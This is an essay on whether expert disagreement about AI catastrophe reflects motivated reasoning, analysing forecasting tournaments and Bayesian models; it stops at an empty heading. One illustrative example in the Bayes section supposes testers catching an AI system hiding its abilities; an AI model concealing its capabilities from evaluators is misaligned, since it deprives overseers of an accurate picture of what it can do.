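# Detecting Motivated Reasoning in Expert Disagreements About AI Catastrophe

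## Why a refusal to change one's mind is hard to interpret

Experts disagree by an unusually wide margin about how likely artificial intelligence is to cause a catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a disaster of comparable scale. Some researchers put the probability within this century at one in four or higher. Others, among them forecasters with long records of accuracy on political and economic questions, put it at one in a thousand or lower. In two organized exercises, in 2022 and 2023, people from both sides spent weeks or months considering each other's arguments and finished close to where they had begun. Participants and onlookers readily explain the stubbornness of the side they oppose by saying that its members do not want to know the truth.

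A person engages in motivated reasoning when a wish to reach a particular conclusion, and not only a wish to be accurate, shapes how they process evidence. The wish for that conclusion is called a directional motive. The usual starting point on the subject is a 1990 review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. Its core idea, as Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) recount in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, is that wanting a conclusion to be true makes a person more likely to reach it. Hutmacher and colleagues point out that someone can badly want both the right answer and one particular answer, so accusing a person of motivated reasoning does not mean accusing them of lying, or even of indifference to truth.

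Critics of each camp easily find motives for its views. People who work for AI companies or invest in them profit if governments and customers stay calm. An academic who dismissed the danger ten years ago would lose face by conceding it now, and it is more comfortable to believe that one's children will live long lives. On the concerned side, safety organizations' funding and people's careers and reputations depend on the danger, and a close social circle rewards members who share the alarm. Some critics see a commercial motive there too, since calling a product powerful enough to end the world can make it sound worth buying. The suspicion also exists within the field. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, a post on a technical AI safety forum, argues that such biases leave the people who study the problem anywhere from slightly to badly overconfident.

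Nearly everyone in the dispute has at least one of these motives, so having one cannot show who is reasoning badly. The evidence has to come from how people handle arguments, and the most visible pattern is that they do not change their minds.

### Four explanations

An expert who hears the other side's case and keeps the same view may have a directional motive, meaning that the same argument would have changed their mind if they had no stake in the answer.

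The main alternative to motivated reasoning is principled resistance, in which people don't change their minds because their background evidence, or their standards for what counts as evidence, give the new argument little weight. A forecaster who has seen many predicted disasters fail to arrive, and who distrusts long chains of reasoning about things nobody has observed, may find no error in an argument for AI catastrophe and still hardly change the forecast. Similarly, a safety researcher who has thought for years about how AI systems pursue goals may be unmoved by the argument that past technologies turned out fine.

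An expert may also refuse to change their mind because they have never heard the other side's case, or have heard only a poor version of it and rejected that. Finally, the expert may understand the case but distrust the people making it, believing they would make it whether or not it was true.

These can occur together in the same person, and distrust in particular can be either a form of principled resistance or the product of a motive. Working out how far an expert with no motive should change their mind helps show why these are so hard for an observer to tell apart.

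### How far an honest forecaster should move

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a probability should change with evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the person's probability for the claim before the evidence, the posterior is the probability after it, and the likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) uses this form, in which a given piece of evidence adds the same amount to everybody's log odds, wherever they started.

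Suppose testers catch an AI system hiding its abilities, and both camps agree that this is three times as probable in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. A skeptic starts with a 0.1% probability of catastrophe and a concerned expert with 25%, roughly where the two camps in the 2023 exercise began. The skeptic's odds go from 1:999 to 3:999, a probability of 0.3%. The concerned expert's odds go from 1:3 to 3:3, a probability of 50%. The expert has moved 25 percentage points and the skeptic a fifth of a point, about 125 times less, yet both gave the evidence its full weight and moved by the same amount in log odds (the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1).

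An onlooker who measures open-mindedness by the change in percentage points would wrongly call the skeptic here closed-minded. Because the gap between the two grew from about 25 points to about 50, the onlooker might also report that evidence had polarized them. On a questionnaire that accepts only whole percentages, the skeptic's answer would not have changed.

By the same arithmetic, the skeptic needs evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of 333 to reach 25%, which is more than five independent findings as strong as the one above. If the concerned expert sees those findings too, that expert's forecast also rises, and their odds still differ by a factor of 333. Evidence that both experts see and weigh equally never narrows the gap in log odds. It can only push both forecasts so close to 0 or 100% that the gap no longer matters.

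All this assumes that the evidence is new. *"Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm" (PMRP)*, a methodological post from Cultural Cognition, a research project on the psychology of risk, warns against inferring motivated reasoning from a failure to change one's mind. Someone with strong priors can give evidence weight and still hold the same view. People who have met an argument many times before a study may also give it a likelihood ratio of one during the study, because their prior already includes it. This second point applies especially to specialists in AI risk, who have heard most of the standard arguments for years.

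Bayes' rule also limits the net change a forecaster can expect in their probability of catastrophe. Before the evidence arrives, the average of their possible posteriors, weighted by how likely they think each one is, must equal their prior. This follows because the probability of seeing a piece of evidence, times the probability of catastrophe given that evidence, is the probability of both together. Adding up these joint probabilities over every possible piece of evidence gives the prior.

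A skeptic who starts at 0.1% can coherently assign at most a 10% chance to finishing the exercise at 1% or higher. The skeptic's possible final estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 0.1%, and a 10% chance of finishing at 1% already contributes that much. Even the 10% figure requires every other outcome to take the skeptic down to exactly zero. If the other outcomes leave the skeptic at 0.05%, the chance of rising to 1% is only about 5%. The chance of reaching 25% can never be more than 0.4%. The limit is much looser for a concerned expert at 25%, who could coherently assign a chance as high as 76% to finishing at 1% or lower.

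A forecaster's current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, so an expert far below 1% should expect to probably stay below it. When most of a skeptical camp does stay below 1%, its members are doing what each of them should have predicted. An expert who gives 0.1% today but sees an even chance of being above 1% next year is incoherent, and should already be at 0.5% or more. But the rule only constrains what forecasters expect, and their expectations can be wrong. If the evidence really warrants 10%, people at 0.1% will be surprised more often than they expect. This is hard to detect in a single exercise because the members of a camp read the same material, so their updates amount to something closer to one observation than to many.

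### How a motive can hide inside a prior

This shows that an honest skeptic would barely change their mind, but not that any particular skeptic is honest, or whether a motivated one would behave differently. A series of models by the political scientist Andrew Little implies that, for one important kind of motive, honest and motivated skeptics would behave the same way.

*Information Theory and Biased Beliefs* (Little, 2022) models a person's belief as a compromise between accuracy and some other goal. It measures inaccuracy by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the belief a person adopts and the belief the evidence warrants, a standard measure that is zero when the two are the same and grows as they separate. A person who cares only about accuracy adopts the warranted belief. If the person also prefers some conclusions to others, the best compromise moves away from the warranted belief.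 *(Politically) Motivated Information Acquisition* (Bronnikov, 2025) restates Little's solution and extends it to quantities that vary continuously. The derivation for a yes-or-no question follows.

1. Let P be the probability the evidence warrants for each state of the world, and let v be the satisfaction the person gets from believing in that state. The person adopts the belief Q that makes expected satisfaction, minus the divergence of Q from P, as large as possible.
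2. There is exactly one solution. Q for each state is P multiplied by e^v, with everything then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.
3. With two states, catastrophe and no catastrophe, the rescaling cancels when one takes odds. The person's odds are the warranted odds times a fixed factor m, where m is e raised to the power v(catastrophe) − v(no catastrophe). Someone who would rather believe that all will be well has an m below 1.
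4. Evidence arrives with likelihood ratio L. The warranted odds rise to L times their old value. The motive has not changed, so m has not changed, and the person's odds are now m × L × the old warranted odds. That is L times the person's own old odds.

The factor m has dropped out of the update. A motivated person of this kind starts from the wrong place and from then on responds to evidence exactly as an unmotivated person with that starting point would. Applied to the two camps and to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the result looks like this:

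| Forecaster | Probability the evidence warrants | Factor from the motive | Forecast before | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmotivated skeptic | 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Skeptic who wants reassurance | 10% | 1/111 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Unmotivated concerned expert | 25% | 1 | 25% | 50% |
| Concerned expert with a stake in the danger | 1% | 33 | 25% | 50% |

An observer sees only the last two columns, where the two skeptics are identical, as are the two concerned experts. Economists and political scientists call this observational equivalence, which means that two explanations predict the same data and so cannot be told apart by it. More data of the same kind would not help, since the match holds for any sequence of evidence. The rule about expected posteriors does not help either, because a motivated forecaster who calculates the average posterior using their own distorted prior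 will find that it equals that prior, just as an honest forecaster does. Little and Nunnari conclude that a motive which only shifts the prior is nearly impossible to detect by any design.

Motivated reasoning still does damage. *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2022) models voters with directional motives and finds that voters with different preferences come to hold different beliefs, and that beliefs respond less to how the politician in office performs. The skeptic who wants reassurance shows the second effect, since evidence that should have raised that person's forecast from 10% to 25% raised it from 0.1% to 0.3%.

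According to Little and Nunnari, people whose motives affect only their priors eventually converge if enough information comes in. This helps little with AI catastrophe. Undoing a factor of 1/111 takes more than four independent findings with a likelihood ratio of 3, and the skeptic must accept each one at that strength. The two camps also seldom agree on what would count as such a finding.

### Motives that leave a trace

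The equivalence holds only if the motive multiplies belief in each state by a factor that stays fixed. An experimenter can hope to detect only motives that don't meet this condition.

The most important motives distort how a person reads, accepts or remembers evidence. In Little and Nunnari's model, each piece of evidence adds its log likelihood ratio to a person's log odds only if the person accepts it, and people accept welcome evidence more often than unwelcome evidence. For example, a concerned expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% might see four warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, and four reassurances, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/3. An expert who accepts all eight stays at 25%, because the warnings and reassurances cancel. An expert who accepts every warning but only two of the reassurances ends with odds nine times as high, at 75%. No choice of prior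 would make a balanced set of evidence produce such a rise. Moving more for evidence that favors one's view than for equally strong evidence against it is called asymmetric updating.

Catching motivated reasoning here requires knowing that the two kinds of evidence were equally strong, which nobody knows outside a laboratory. An honest person who thought two of the reassurances were worthless would also move from 25% to 75%. This is why Little and Nunnari stress that we can't tell from a prior and a posterior whether someone updated correctly unless we also know the true likelihoods. Experimenters have got around this by constructing evidence whose correct effect they can calculate, or by varying whether people learn which side they are on before or after they see the evidence.

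A motive can also be detected if its strength changes partway through an exercise. If an expert defends a forecast in public halfway through and then has a reputation to protect, the factor m changes, and the change in the forecast no longer matches the strength of the evidence.

A third kind of motive concerns the belief itself rather than the state of the world. Bronnikov notes, following Little, that people who care what their own probabilities are can respond to evidence in ways no Bayesian would, but regards such motives as less natural, since someone may like to believe in peace but would hardly like to believe in an 87% chance of war. That seems too quick for the AI dispute, where researchers tell one another their probabilities of doom and classify one another by them, so an expert may well want to remain a person who says "under 1%." Such a person would update normally at 0.1% but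 stop just below 1%.

### Trust in sources, and the climate precedent

Political scientists had much the same argument about public opinion on climate change. A popular explanation for the gap between Democrats and Republicans in the United States was that Republicans reject the science because they dislike its conclusion. In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2018) accept that this may happen but argue that the studies do not show it. To show it, a researcher would have to document that a person wants to reach a particular conclusion and adjusts how they process information to reach it. Druckman and McGrath argue that most of the studies fit equally well with people who want to be accurate but trust different sources.

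Their argument starts from the role of credibility in Bayesian updating, which the odds formula leaves implicit. How far a person's belief moves depends on how credible they find the new information, and Bayes' rule doesn't require two people to find it equally credible. Two climate skeptics might read a scientific report and a news article about a climate hoax, dismiss the report, believe the article, and end up with the same opinion for different reasons. One is protecting a belief, while the other has little trust in scientists and a lot in the newspaper, and would weigh their words the same way on any subject.

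Druckman and McGrath discuss experiments whose results could reflect either motivated reasoning or an effort to be accurate. In one, by Druckman and Toby Bolsen, a message about the scientific consensus raised belief in human-caused warming among Democrats and less knowledgeable Republicans, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. This looks like motivated rejection by the people best equipped for it, but it is also how people would respond if they knew something about climate scientists as a group and did not trust them. In another researcher's experiment, Republicans saw one of eight messages, each in the voice of a former congressman who called for government action on the climate. None of the eight raised support and three lowered it. Even this backlash could come from trying to be accurate, since a listener who thinks a speaker is well informed but has opposed interests can reasonably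 take the speech as a reason to do the opposite.

If distrust causes the resistance, a communicator can find a messenger the audience believes or produce evidence that meets its standards, but if a directional motive causes it, neither will do much until the motive changes. Anyone who designs another round of debate between AI forecasters must also choose which cause to address. Both camps have sources to distrust. The skeptic can discount a paper from an organization that exists to reduce AI risk, and the concerned researcher can discount a reassuring essay by an executive with shares in an AI company.

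When people are unsure how reliable a source is, their prior on the question at issue should affect how they judge its information. The two authors instead treat judging information without regard to that prior as a mark of accuracy-seeking. Suppose both camps think a certain institute is equally likely to be honest or alarmist. An honest institute would publish a warning with a probability of 90% if catastrophe were coming and 10% if it were not, while an alarmist one would publish regardless. If the warning appears, then by Bayes' rule the expert who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% should put the chance that the institute is honest at 23%, and the expert who puts catastrophe at 0.1% should put it at 9%. Neither expert has a motive, and they now disagree about the institute because they already disagreed about AI.

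That link between beliefs also supports the best reply to Druckman and McGrath, which is that a motive can itself produce a prior or a standing distrust. Hutmacher and colleagues note that people may believe something because they want it to be true, or want it to be true because they sincerely believe it. *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (Little, 2019) shows how the first kind of belief can distort others. Suppose a reader who likes a politician sees a newspaper report that the politician is corrupt. The reader has no feelings about the newspaper, but can reconcile the report with a good opinion of the politician only if the newspaper is biased, and so concludes that it is. The same thing happens to the skeptic in the table whose evidence warrants a forecast of 10% but whose wish for reassurance lowers it to 0.1%. After the institute's warning, this person's trust in the institute is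 9%, the same as the honest skeptic's. Without the motive, it would have been 15%. The wish for reassurance has lowered this person's trust in an institute they had no wish to distrust, although every step after the distorted prior follows Bayes' rule.

If a person's responses fit accuracy-seeking with different trust, they therefore don't prove motivated reasoning, but they don't rule it out. Druckman and McGrath say there is little clear evidence either way. Motivated reasoning could also affect how an expert treats arguments today, or how the expert came by the outlook they bring to those arguments. Someone might join a circle of people worried about AI at twenty because their friends had joined, absorb its forecasts, and then weigh every later paper fairly. An exercise that begins when this person is thirty-five could show that they treat arguments fairly, but it could not distinguish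 them from a colleague who reached the same forecast by reading alone.

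## The 2022 tournament in which experts failed to persuade each other

The larger of the two exercises was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate predictions on short-range questions such as who will win a foreign election. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats. The institute asked all of them how likely each threat was to devastate or end humanity, put them on teams and offered prizes for useful arguments.

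Ezra Karger, the economist who led the project, described its four stages to Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined separate teams of superforecasters or experts and revised their forecasts. In the third stage the organizers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words in all. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash.

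In an account written with the institute, Rose Hadshar gives the final median forecasts for AI from about 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters. Catastrophe here means that AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| AI outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
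| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | Ratio of the two | 35 | 7 | 6 |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | Ratio of the two | 200 | 37 | 8 |

Experts were no more pessimistic than the other group about extinction from natural causes such as an asteroid, for which the historical record supplies a base rate. Both groups put the chance at about 0.004%.

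### How far the groups moved

Before the debate, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but shrank by less than a fifth in log odds, as the experts' odds went from about 13 times the superforecasters' to about 8 times. Both groups lowered their estimates, so the experts moved part of the way toward the superforecasters, who moved slightly away from them.

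Persuasion may not have caused even the experts' shift. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that news during those months could have caused it. He also said that the result is statistically significant only if the forecasts are treated as independent, which is doubtful for people who had been debating on teams. Many participants also dropped out before the end, including 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters, according to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. If the more worried experts left first, the median would fall without anyone changing their mind, although Karger thinks that those who left would not have changed their forecasts much.

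The institute concluded that few minds had changed, even among the most active participants. Avital Morris, writing with the institute, recalls that its staff had expected argument to bring the two groups to similar probabilities.

### The search for confirming evidence

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, would find the stalemate puzzling if the participants were Bayesians methodically weighing weak evidence about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if the participants had limited rationality and looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and if they were less restrained the further off the risk of an embarrassing error was.

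The stalemate is less puzzling for Bayesians than this suggests, because the two groups in the tournament had no reason to share a prior. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two Bayesians cannot go on disagreeing once their probabilities are common knowledge between them, but his theorem applies only if they have the same prior.

The other half of the explanation may or may not involve motivated reasoning. People can look for confirming evidence out of habit, with no stake in the answer, which would not count. But the reference to embarrassment suggests something closer to a directional motive, which people restrain when they expect to be checked. Andrew Little's model, in which a belief is a compromise between accuracy and some other goal, shows how this could work. Suppose the motive multiplies a concerned expert's odds of catastrophe by 33 on a question nobody will ever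 check. If the prospect of a check makes accuracy matter five times as much to them, the factor shrinks to the fifth root of 33, which is about 2. The same expert could then give sensible forecasts for next year but extreme ones for 2100.

But such a factor cancels out of the update, so it can explain an extreme forecast but not a refusal to update. The wish can explain the refusal only if it affects which evidence people look for or accept. Karger and colleagues cite two patterns as consistent with confirmatory search. Strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme long-range forecasts but not short-range ones, and they overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Neither pattern is a record of what evidence anyone read or ignored.

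### Extreme about 2100, ordinary about 2024

Honest disagreement about what advanced AI will do also produces the first pattern. Two forecasters might agree that there is an 80% chance of very capable AI by 2100 and almost no chance of it before 2030. If one thinks such AI would have a 30% chance of leading to catastrophe and the other thinks 0.5%, their forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 are 24% and 0.4%. They agree on every question about chips, spending or test scores in the next few years, because nothing they disagree about will have happened by then.

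AI experts expected advanced AI by 2046 and superforecasters by 2060, a modest gap for such a question, but they disagreed much more about what would follow. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. In their written debates, the less worried participants were more confident that people would learn to align AI with human values, and that regulation or collective restraint would keep risky systems out of use. Karger's team also compared the third of participants most worried about AI with the third least worried, and found little difference in their median answers to short-range questions. Karger suggested that this was because a flat line and an exponential curve are hard to tell apart near the start. When 38 of the short-range questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute's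 *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported no correlation between accuracy on them and beliefs about existential risk.

Whether disagreement grows with the time horizon also depends on the scale. In percentage points, the gap between experts and superforecasters on extinction from AI widens from almost nothing in 2030 to 2.6 points in 2100. As a ratio, it narrows from 200 to 8. If people become more extreme when they are less likely to be found out, the ratio should grow. This doesn't refute the confirmatory-search explanation, which concerns the most worried participants and not experts in general. The 2030 extinction forecasts also carried little risk of embarrassment, since someone at 0.02% and someone at 0.0001% both expect humanity to survive to 2030. Still, a claim that forecasts are more extreme at long range needs to specify the scale before it can count as evidence.

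Such small numbers may not measure beliefs at all. The institute separately asked members of the public for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2%. It then showed the same people the probabilities of eight or ten known rare events and asked again, and the median fell to one in 30 million. Karger's team had not tried this on the experts or superforecasters, who are more used to thinking in probabilities. But the change of format moved the public's answer by a factor of 600,000, while the experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of 8.

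### Guessing what the others will say

The second pattern comes from an unusual feature of the tournament. Organizers can pay people for accuracy about next year, but a bonus payable in 2100 would not motivate them. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock et al., 2022) proposed supplementing ordinary accuracy scores with tests of how well forecasters predict each other's judgments, a method called reciprocal scoring. On each long-range question, participants therefore gave their own probability, for which they received no accuracy payment, and then predicted the superforecasters' forecast and the experts' forecast. They earned more the closer these two predictions came to the groups' actual forecasts, which they could not see at the time.

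The method works if the target group is accurate. If someone trusts a group of good forecasters to get close to the truth but doesn't know what they will say, the best way to predict their answer is to estimate the truth. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested this on questions with checkable answers. As Karger described the experiment, 500 members of the public simply gave forecasts, 500 were paid for accuracy, and 500 were paid for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the first. The logic is weaker for AI risk because many participants thought the target group was wrong. A concerned expert who considers superforecasters complacent should give a much lower number when predicting their forecast than when estimating the risk.

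Strong proponents of AI risk, then, should have been able to make high forecasts themselves while correctly predicting low ones from others, but they guessed too high. They may have wanted to believe that informed people agreed with them. They could also have made this error without any such motive, because an honest person's own opinion is evidence about other people's. Suppose an AI expert thinks it equally likely that 70% of AI experts are worried or that only 30% are. If the expert is worried, they should raise the probability of the first possibility to 70%, and so expect 58% of their colleagues to be worried. An unworried expert who reasons the same way expects 42%, so both expect to be in the majority.

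Forecasters' acquaintances would strengthen the effect. According to a passage from the tournament report quoted beneath the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, among whom concern about AI is common. Someone who has mostly discussed AI risk with effective altruists will overestimate how worried other people are, unless they correct for this.

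The timing of the feedback is evidence against the simplest version of the confirmatory-search explanation, in which people indulge their biases where nobody will check them. The organizers could check a prediction about other participants' forecasts as soon as those forecasts were in, and they paid for accuracy. If people are less biased when they expect to be checked soon, they should have been less biased in these predictions. A defender can answer that the wish distorts a person's view of AI, and that the person then uses ordinary inference from this view to predict what reasonable people will think. That is possible, but a defender who says so concedes that people reasoned honestly from their own forecasts to other people's.

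The mixed teams would allow a better test, because in the third stage participants learned what people from the other group believed. If the strong proponents had overestimated support for their view because they mostly knew people who shared it, their guesses should have become more accurate after that stage, whereas a wish to be in the majority would have kept them high. The comparison would have to be limited to people who read their new teammates' forecasts.

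### Whether the skeptics took the same test

In their abstract, Karger and colleagues report both patterns for strong proponents of AI risk but give no matching result for strong skeptics. Confirmatory search should affect both sides. A skeptic who looks for reassurance should make unusually low long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones, and should underestimate how worried other people are.

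Hadshar reports that among both superforecasters and experts, people who predicted others' forecasts better also gave lower probabilities of disaster. The five AI experts in the top fifth of predictors had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole. This might mean that skeptics understand other people's views better. It might also be because most forecasts in the tournament were low, since a participant who assumes that everybody agrees with them will score well if their own forecast is close to the group's. The superforecasters' higher scores came entirely from predicting other superforecasters. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts, and Hadshar suggests that their advantage may come from being a small social group whose members have often discussed forecasts with one another. If so, their higher scores are another possible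 effect of like-minded company.

Measuring errors in percentage points can also hide a skeptic's errors. When the true median is 0.38%, a skeptic who guesses 0.01% is off by 0.37 percentage points, while a concerned participant who guesses 5% is off by 4.62. Measured in odds, the skeptic is off by a factor of 38 and the concerned participant by a factor of 14. A study that used percentage points would find a bias mainly among the concerned, even if the skeptics had projected their own views at least as much.

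### Too little engagement

Several participants blamed the stalemate on poor debate. In the comments on the announcement, one recalled teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, hastily written notes, and feedback that took more than a week to arrive, by which time the participant had forgotten the question. Another had never known a comment thread to change anyone's views on something so complicated. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. Some participants on each side also complained that the other side had only a shallow understanding of AI.

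Karger read the discussions as they happened and thought some were excellent, while others resembled two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. In one kind of exchange, an expert would cite the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence, and the discussion would get no further. A superforecaster who discounts such testimony on every subject is showing principled resistance, though it might look to the expert like a refusal to listen.

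If participants never took in the other side's case, their failure to change their minds reveals nothing about how they would have treated it. Karger replies that critics can always say this, however many hours people spend, and that the tournament engaged experts and superforecasters more than earlier studies had. The Forecasting Research Institute found that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, which supports Karger's reply, and its 2023 follow-up found moderate evidence against low engagement as the explanation. Low engagement can itself be biased, though. Someone who is tired will skip long posts whether or not they agree with them, while someone looking for confirmation will skip mostly the posts they disagree with. Researchers could distinguish these cases using a log of what each participant opened, but not using the forecasts.

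### Newcomers and old hands at a public talk

A more recent study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), surveyed the audience of a book event at Harvard University in March 2026, whose members had different amounts of prior exposure to the arguments. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after the event. It asked them to choose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed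 it largely unimpeded.

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. One attendee had heard nothing about the subject before. The others divided as follows:

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
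| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Familiarity did not noticeably predict people's estimates before the event, so having started higher, with less room to rise, does not explain why the more knowledgeable attendees' estimates stayed the same.

The experts may have moved less because their estimates already took into account arguments that were new to the newcomers. Or their reasoning may have been motivated, since people who have thought and talked about AI risk for years have a position to protect and know enough to find fault with whatever threatens it. Under either explanation, people would change their estimates less the more familiar they were with the subject.

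The direction of the talk is slight evidence for the honest explanation. Most of the audience was already worried, and a worried expert looking for confirmation should have welcomed an hour with Soares and left more worried, but none of the ten did. A motive could still explain this if the experts wanted to keep the estimates they had settled on. The evidence is also limited, because there were only ten experts, they rated their own expertise, only two changed their estimates, and some may have been skeptics to begin with.

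The change in the newcomers' estimates is equally hard to interpret. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of real updating. But people swayed by a good speaker would also become more confident. The survey had no control group, and one of its authors was the speaker. The authors acknowledge that respondents may have felt some pressure to agree with the case for danger they had just heard.

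Inexperience with the subject did not have the same effect in the tournament. The superforecasters were generalists, and many must have known the arguments about AI less well than the AI experts did. Yet in log odds their median moved less than half as far as the experts' did, and it moved away from the position the experts were arguing for. They may have had stricter standards of evidence than a lecture audience, less patience, or a stake in being hard to impress. To separate prior exposure from the other causes, a researcher would need to give experts an argument they had never seen. If the experts had held their views only because they already knew the old arguments, a new one should move them about as far as it moves a newcomer.

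## The 2023 collaboration between skeptical and concerned forecasters

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people, more time and a single subject. It brought together eleven forecasters who doubted that AI would destroy humanity and eleven who thought it might. They took part in an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people with opposing views agree on questions or tests and work on them together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that after eight weeks neither camp had moved far toward the other. But the organizers also recorded why people changed their forecasts and how they would change them if certain events happened by 2030, and these records are better evidence about motives than the final forecasts are.

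The eleven skeptics came from the 2022 tournament, where they had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned camp consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended candidates, and the organizers then searched more widely. The organizers expected everyone in this camp to forecast above 10%, but three people started at 10% or lower. The two camps disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse that leaves humanity with a tiny population or destitute for at least a million years.

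Each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp every two weeks, and moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long conversations. Between calls, participants argued on an online forum and helped the organizers come up with about 250 possible cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31, but this is weak evidence about who was more willing to listen. The organizers paid by the hour, let participants choose to work 3 to 10 hours a week, and gave the skeptics extra work. The skeptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this may be the most important century in history, and most of them attended three question sessions with AI risk specialists. Rosenberg and colleagues mention no comparable reading or sessions on the skeptical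 case for the concerned participants. If either group had too little exposure to the other side's case, it was probably the concerned group.

### How far people moved

The median skeptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned median moved 250 times as far in percentage points, which makes the skeptics look immovable, but only about 1.6 times as far in log odds. The skeptics' median odds were multiplied by 1.20, from 1:999 to about 1:832, and the concerned camp's by 0.75, from 1:3 to 1:4. These are changes of 0.18 and 0.29 in log odds.

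How much the camps converged also depends on the scale. The gap between their medians shrank by a fifth in percentage points, from 24.9 to 19.9, but by about 8% in log odds. The concerned group's median odds fell from 333 times the skeptics' to 208 times.

A median can stay still while the people around it move in opposite directions. Fifteen of the 22 participants changed their forecasts for some reason other than a typing error:

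| Camp | Before | After | Odds multiplied by | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 65% | 55% | 0.66 | AI might take over without humans dying out |
| Concerned | 60% | 30% | 0.29 | Rising public concern makes a slowdown likelier |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 0.75 | People took the risk more seriously than expected |
| Concerned | 22.9% | 17.5% | 0.71 | A historical comparison looked less bleak |
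| Concerned | 21% | 18% | 0.83 | Regulation now seemed likely |
| Concerned | 4% | 2.4% | 0.59 | None |
| Skeptical | 3% | 2% | 0.66 | Regulation may cause AI to stagnate |
| Skeptical | 1.5% | 1% | 0.66 | Consistency with another answer |
| Skeptical | 0.4% | 1.1% | 2.8 | The transition to AI supremacy looked risky |
| Skeptical | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.50 | Had been hedging upward |
| Skeptical | 0.1% | 0.12% | 1.2 | Uncertainty about AI's future development |
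| Skeptical | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2.0 | More outcomes counted as catastrophe than first thought |
| Skeptical | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.20 | None for the fall |
| Skeptical | 0.05% | 0.07% | 1.4 | 77 years is a long time |
| Skeptical | 0.000001% | 0.0001% | 100 | Expected the forecast to rise later |

The median concerned participant's odds changed by a factor of 1.2 and the median skeptic's by about 1.7, counting participants who didn't change their forecasts but excluding the typing error. Skeptics typically moved further, but five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, and the group's median hardly changed. This comparison is weak evidence, because very small forecasts can change by large factors for slight reasons. The skeptic whose odds rose a hundredfold admitted that part of the change had "very little in the way of logic" behind it.

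That skeptic also had a good reason. On a call, the skeptic had guessed there was an even chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upward, and then realized the forecast must already be too low. This correction follows from Bayes' rule. Someone determined to keep the forecast low could easily have ignored the inconsistency.

### Why the concerned camp became less worried

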